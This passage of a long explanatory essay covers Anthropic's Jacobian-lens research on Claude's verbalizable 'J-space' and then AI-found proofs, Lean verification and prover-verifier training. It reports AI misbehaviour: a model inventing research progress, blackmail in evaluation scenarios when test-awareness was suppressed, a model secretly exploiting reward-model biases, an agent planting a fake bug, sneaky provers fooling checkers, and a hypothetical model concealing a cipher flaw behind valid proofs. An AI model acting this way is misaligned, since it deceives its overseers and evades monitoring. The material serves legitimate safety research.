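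This is partly built into the method, which looks for directions that affect what the model says. A fairer test used concept vectors made without the lens, like the one for bread in the injection experiments. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept vector was in the J-space. The researchers split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, scaled the two to equal strength and repeated the swap. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainders. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainders had no effect.

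The model can also put something in its J-space on request. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top token across several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Merely mentioning a concept can have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it, so the fruit example may not show much control. The arithmetic is better evidence because the prompt contained neither nine nor seven. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt never mentioned it. Similarly, people who try not to think about a white bear tend to think about it anyway.

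To test whether the model reasons with these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken step produced the answer that matched the swap 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

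Swapping an unspoken step such as "spider" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. If the swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8", both should take effect at the same depth. The lens can also show the order of the steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order.

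A workspace should also make one concept available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the tokens.

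### What the model does without it

Some tasks use the same information without relying on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

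The same split appears in the counting Claude uses to decide when to start a new line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. Apparently, the question brought into the J-space a count that the model otherwise used without putting it into words.

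The researchers then suppressed the J-space much more broadly by removing, at every position, the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to say. In the heaviest version, performance on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model still answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a passage almost as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, as one would expect if written reasoning can substitute for the J-space.

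The line between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is less clear than the summary for general readers suggests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts as something that doesn't involve the J-space, yet performance on trivia questions fell without it. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will need it. They call a task automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, and accept that this only partly matches what is automatic for people.

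Suppressing some of the J-space also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of an imagined person's experience, so the effect is little evidence of whether Claude's reports about itself are accurate.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory tries to explain how people can report and reason with some of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised systems work in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Philosophers call this availability "access consciousness" and distinguish it from having experiences. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access consciousness.

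Part of their case is that the rest of the network responds unusually strongly to the J-space. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads, 1 per cent of those in the middle layers, also seemed to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. Switching off these heads reduced how often the model reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce it.

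The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, called the result a landmark. But *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) also describes several differences between Claude and the brain, and Anthropic's team ran new experiments in response to the first draft.

One difference was the lack of evidence for "ignition". When an image is barely visible, a person's brain activity tends either to surge or to die away, with little in between. The Anthropic team blended the input vectors for two countries in different proportions. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, the activation switched sharply to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, though the switch appeared in the whole activation as well as in the J-space.

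Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was a lot for a workspace, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The team gave the model lists of unrelated words and found that only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read a few of them, including animals it had not yet reached. Many of the 25 vectors therefore seem to be different words for one idea.

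Another difference is that the brain sustains its workspace with signals that cycle through the same circuits, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers, and the text the model writes and then rereads, might partly make up for this. They also suspect that the J-space gives a model only limited insight into itself, and cite Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers.

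*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects three essays that Anthropic invited. In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. A model might have a set of representations that it can report and reason with. These might form a single stream, with shared machinery that controls what enters the stream and what it affects. That stream might connect separate specialised systems, as in global workspace theory. The four find strong evidence for the set, suggestive evidence for the stream, and no demonstration of the specialised systems. The lens selects vectors that affect later output, so the ones it found could have little else in common. They consider the work significant evidence of access consciousness, but remain very uncertain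 about whether language models have experiences.

### Tests on open models

Neel Nanda wrote the remaining commentary. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He offers no strong opinion on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had only a weak effect on what the model reported. Instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect, and a test of reasoning across languages worked well. The two-step questions seemed successful at first, but the team then found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may represent in closely related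 ways. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. The results therefore support the existence of readable intermediate concepts more than they support the detailed account of silent reasoning.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post, reports less favourable results on a much older and smaller model. On one measure the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, and fitting it on 150 pieces of text instead of 30 barely helped. In the first seven layers, it ranked more than a thousand tokens above the correct answer. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a rich workspace, a poor one or none, so either the lens or the model could be responsible for the poor results. The post also discusses a suggestion from a reader called phoenix that the lens partly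 reflects how common each token is.

More tests should follow, because the method takes little compute. Nanda notes that a lens fitted on 10 prompts is almost as good as one fitted on 1,000. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets anyone try the method on a Qwen model, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for several open models. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*, monitoring a small set of tokens while a model writes adds almost no computation.

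### Thoughts the model does not state

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of misbehaviour that a model's output would not show. In one safety test of Opus 4.5, a search returned invented news that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored the news and reported made-up research progress. As it read the results, the top tokens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text from outside. Nanda was impressed because this explanation would not have occurred to him.

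They also applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 during a version of the blackmail test. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about an executive's affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When they removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

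Nanda points out that removing these vectors may just stop the model from writing such words, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of suspicion the model keeps silent from the effect of suspicion it states. He still expects some real effect, because the model originally avoided blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test. In most of the altered runs, it also refused to blackmail, usually on ethical grounds.

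The team also tested models whose hidden aims were already known. One was trying to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, like the model that auditors investigated with an autoencoder. When the tested model began its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?" The words never appeared in a comparison model, and neither showed up with the logit lens. But Nanda warns that artificial training of this kind may make an aim unusually easy to see, a problem that also affected earlier tests with planted secrets.

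In another experiment, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing the option it liked less, for example in a choice between animal welfare and cheap food. The token "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, much more so than when they made the model choose its preferred option. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the choice it had been given, so someone who read only the answer would have seen no sign of a conflict.

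Some of these reactions seem to belong to the Assistant character rather than to the network in general. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared in the J-space while Claude was still reading the message. Before post-training, the same network's J-space contained words such as "pain" and "feels" instead. Post-training had apparently filled more of the J-space with the Assistant's reactions. These experiments don't establish that the lens would reveal a goal the network pursued apart from the character it plays.

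### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Start Haiku 4.5 on thousands of tasks and stop each one partway through.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
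3. Have the model write a reply with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce only that reply.

The training never rewards or demonstrates better behaviour in the task itself, and the later tests never ask the model to reflect.

In one test, the model had to summarise a session in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. In role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the trained model's score on the first test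 rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. In the role-plays, removing a similar set of vectors reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

Nanda liked the experiment but didn't think it offered much support for the workspace account, since several theories could have motivated it. For example, practice at writing about honesty might simply make the Assistant a more honest character. The removal experiment does show that the new behaviour depended on these directions, at least on the first test. Developers who use the method should be careful about treating the same words in the model's J-space as evidence of honesty afterwards, because the training will have put them there.

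### What the words leave out

Even within the J-space, a list of words doesn't explain what the model is doing. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without showing how the model connects them. The word "fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 judged that someone else's search results were false, and also when Opus 4.6 was inventing a software flaw. An investigator who saw only that word could not tell whether the model had detected a deception or was committing one. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of some lists, and can't say whether these are noise or something they fail to recognise.

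The lens can name only concepts that have their own token, so what it reveals depends on the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. In Qwen, some Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" became active when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line of verse that looked like prose. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns or continue a rhyme. A model with only English tokens might process ambiguity in the same way without the lens revealing it.

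In roughly the first third of the network, the lens finds almost nothing. Either those layers contain nothing that can be put into words, or an average over so many later layers is too crude to detect it, so the size of the unreadable part is uncertain. A better lens would probably make some of it readable, but the line-breaking experiment suggests that some would stay unreadable, because the model was using a count that became readable only when someone asked about it.

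Nanda recommends using the lens to suggest explanations, which investigators then check in other ways. He expects it to raise false alarms and miss important things. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. If training reinforced a form of misbehaviour often enough, the model might do it as automatically as it breaks lines, without any word for it appearing in the J-space.

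## Machine-made proofs: checking a result without following the mind that found it

The methods so far all try to establish what is going on inside a model, and each leaves some doubt about its account. In mathematics, people often don't need such an account. Anyone with enough patience can check the steps of a proof, and their validity doesn't depend on who found them. A proof can therefore give readers excellent grounds for believing a reasoner much stronger than they are.

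This works because checking is usually much easier than finding. The most famous open question in computer science, whether P = NP, is roughly whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal one. In 2022, Fortnow's "dream task" for AI was only to fill in the details of a research paper's informal proofs and verify them. Fortnow now admits to not having imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

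### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can state a theorem precisely and write a proof of it. Every step has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A fairly small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The software that helped write the proof can therefore be enormous and unreliable without letting an invalid proof through. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check on another computer.

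Formal proofs have to include a lot that mathematicians normally skip. In *Complexity and Lean*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give the example of a well-known argument that needs *n*ᵏ / 2ⁿ to be less than 1. This is true once *n* is large enough, but if *k* is 3 it fails for every *n* from 2 to 9, so a Lean proof must deal with short inputs separately. The argument also assumes that a computer can combine some simple operations in a reasonable time. Fortnow left this out of his own 2025 presentation of the proof because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

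The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind could write a valid proof of the wrong statement. A theorem can also be empty. Anything is true of "every number that is both even and odd", because there are no such numbers. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether it means what it should. This may take care, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

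Neither check involves the prover's thinking. The kernel needs only the finished proof, and the person needs only the statement. The checks work equally well if the prover found the argument by luck or was trying to mislead everyone.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted a hypothesis that many results in computer science relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". Each condition mentions at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which for 300 variables is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

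Cleverer methods don't try every choice. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, the best known method in August took time proportional to about 1.307ⁿ, which is about 2 to the power 0.386*n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that 0.386 can't be lowered past some number *c* > 0, so that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2 to the power *cn*.

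Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a puzzle with *n* variables and *m* conditions as:

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The O( ) notation hides constants that don't depend on *n* or *m*. The first factor grows slowly enough to ignore here. In the second, the exponent per variable is a constant times log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Whatever the value of *c*, the algorithm is eventually faster than 2 to the power *cn*, so the hypothesis is false, and so is a stronger version known as SETH. The result doesn't settle whether P = NP, and it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT takes too many extra variables.

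The exponent shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, it would look like this:

| Number of variables | Exponent per variable |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.32 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 |

Even on these generous assumptions, the new algorithm would not beat the old record of 0.386 until the puzzle had far more variables than the universe has atoms. Its actual performance is worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the version with the best bound tries every choice if there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions.

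So nobody can test this result by running the program. On any puzzle that fits into a computer's memory, the algorithm would behave exactly like the crudest method. The proof is the only evidence that it is faster, so accepting the result depends to an unusual degree on trusting an argument.

OpenAI released a Lean proof with its paper. The Lean version has a slightly weaker bound than the printed one, but it is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended result, so Szeider also read the statement and found that it does, for the weaker bound. This check matters because Lean needs a definition of what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. If that definition let a program do unlimited work in a single step, the theorem would be trivial.

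Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), states that AI models wrote the Lean proof, that other instances of the same models reviewed it, and that models, "not a mechanical check", compared it with the printed version. The headline makes this sound worse than it is, because Lean's kernel is not a copy of Claude and checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Only the match between the formal proof and the English one depended on the copies. If they missed a slip in the English, the theorem would still be true, but people learning the argument from the paper would be misled. A mistake in the formal statement would be more serious, and copies of one model might all overlook it for the same reason, so somebody else should read the statement.

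### A readable proof and the path to it

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, producing 14 million tokens of output. That is perhaps ten million words, or about four months of full-time reading. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, still labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

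OpenAI's text also needed work. The company asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and verify the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis it was. The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) relays Impagliazzo's view that nobody could have read the first version they received. The group made a clearer version before the release. It also planned to produce a proof that people could read in full, and to hold an online review meeting by the end of the year and another in person in 2027.

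Two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof by October 28, two days after the announcement. Both gave up the best possible bound to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow and Gasarch recommend starting with O'Donnell's.

Another example concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. For decades computer scientists had looked for a method of finding one that needs no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on November 23. According to their statement, which appears in Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI",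 OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Such rewriting probably recovers only part of how the AI found the idea. O'Donnell and Kintali had the finished argument to work from, so their proofs may well keep its central trick, and a reader who learns that trick learns something the AI came up with. But the finished argument leaves out the dead ends and whatever made the model try this approach and not another. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, at least three of them about the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A reader can learn from the paper what the octonions are for, if the proof uses them, but not what led Claude to them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification in 1938, and papers by humans also leave out how the result was discovered.

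Rewriting a proof sometimes produces an entirely different one. *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how Fortnow, as a student in 1985, spent many hours on an early manuscript of the switching lemma and checked every step. When Fortnow started presenting the details to an adviser, the adviser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing." Fortnow understood the lemma only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof that built on someone else's. This is no problem for a mathematician, because the new proof explains the lemma at least as well as the old one. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) mentions that in August 2026 Terence Tao posted what he called a "digestion" of the proof of Sendov's conjecture, a statement about polynomials. The term suits this kind of rewriting, because the result need not resemble the original proof.

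The difference matters much more to someone who wants to oversee the AI. O'Donnell's paper covers 3-SAT and contains almost nothing about the model. To learn how the model reached the result, readers would have to study its activations or go back to the 14 million tokens of written reasoning, which may not faithfully reflect how it did so.

### Whether solving is enough

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026), on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

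The proxy used to be good because people who solved a famous problem nearly always had to develop new ideas, which they could then teach to others. A machine can break that connection by supplying the solution first. The declaration didn't slow this down. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. By comparison, the group that was planning meetings into 2027 had a single result to digest, which suggests that the medallists were right about where the shortage would be.

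Fortnow partly answers complaints about how badly OpenAI's papers were written by pointing out that early versions of human proofs are often no better. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a landmark of the 1990s, even after hearing its authors explain it, and had to trust that others had read it. Irit Dinur later produced a clearer proof. Readers today can also ask an AI for help with a difficult step, and Fortnow thinks Claude writes proofs up better than OpenAI's model does. The PCP example shows that mathematicians did not always understand everything they relied on. It is a weaker reply to the declaration, because at least one person had normally understood a human proof by the time it was published.

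When it released the ETH result, OpenAI described its manuscripts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts, acting as "shepherds", would organise groups to understand. This concedes the medallists' distinction between a solution and understanding, and leaves academics most of the work of getting from one to the other, for which Impagliazzo and the others received no payment.

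It is also unclear what understanding a proof involves. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) approaches the question through computer programs, which have deep formal links with proofs. In his 1980s thesis, Letovsky drew on recordings of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained software, and tried to model how a reader recognises familiar patterns in code. If understanding a proof is similar, readers need to see it as an arrangement of moves they already know. A proof made of moves nobody had seen before could then be correct but opaque until people learned them, much as grandmasters had to practise on AlphaZero's moves.

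### Training a model to be checkable

Most answers are not in Lean. For those in ordinary language, developers could try to train a model to write in a way that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. They repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to judge from a written solution whether the answer is correct.
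2. Train a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. Train the verifier again with the new solutions included.

The sneaky solutions keep the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a more careful verifier will accept.

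The researchers then gave solutions to people who had little time to judge them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

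The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax. The method also produced, as a by-product, a model that was good at fooling people. Like any written reasoning, a solution that convinces the verifier may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, though this hardly matters for school mathematics. A bigger difficulty is that the verifier learned from an answer key, which nobody has for the questions where people most need help.

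*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by using two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to translate the solutions into a form that is easy to check, without changing the answers. This is close to what O'Donnell did for the ETH proof. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), study a related set-up in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many small parts that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. Their debate rules let the honest side win with about as much effort as the dishonest side uses, but the guarantee is theoretical and depends on assumptions about how stable the argument is.

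### Questions with no formal statement

Proof checking could extend some way beyond mathematics. An AI that writes a program might prove that the program never changes a file outside a certain folder, and the kernel would check that proof. But the customer also wants the program to be useful, and nobody knows how to state that in Lean. The same is true of most requests people make of AI systems, such as for advice on whether to take a job or a plan for running a hospital. A proof can cover the parts of a plan that someone has made precise, but the mistakes may be in the other parts.

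A precise statement can be the wrong one to prove. In the example of the diamond vault, "The camera will show a diamond on the pedestal" is easy to formalise, but the system could prove it about a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake. The owners mean "The diamond will still be there", and stating that formally brings back the problem of ontology mismatch.

Motives are even harder to verify by proof. To prove that a network is not deceiving anyone, somebody would first have to define which patterns of activations count as deception. A valid proof also doesn't show why the prover offered it. Suppose a company asks a model whether its new cipher is secure, and the model has found a way to break it. The model could reply with five true theorems about the cipher's strengths, each with a valid proof. Lean would accept all five, and the company would still not know about the weakness.
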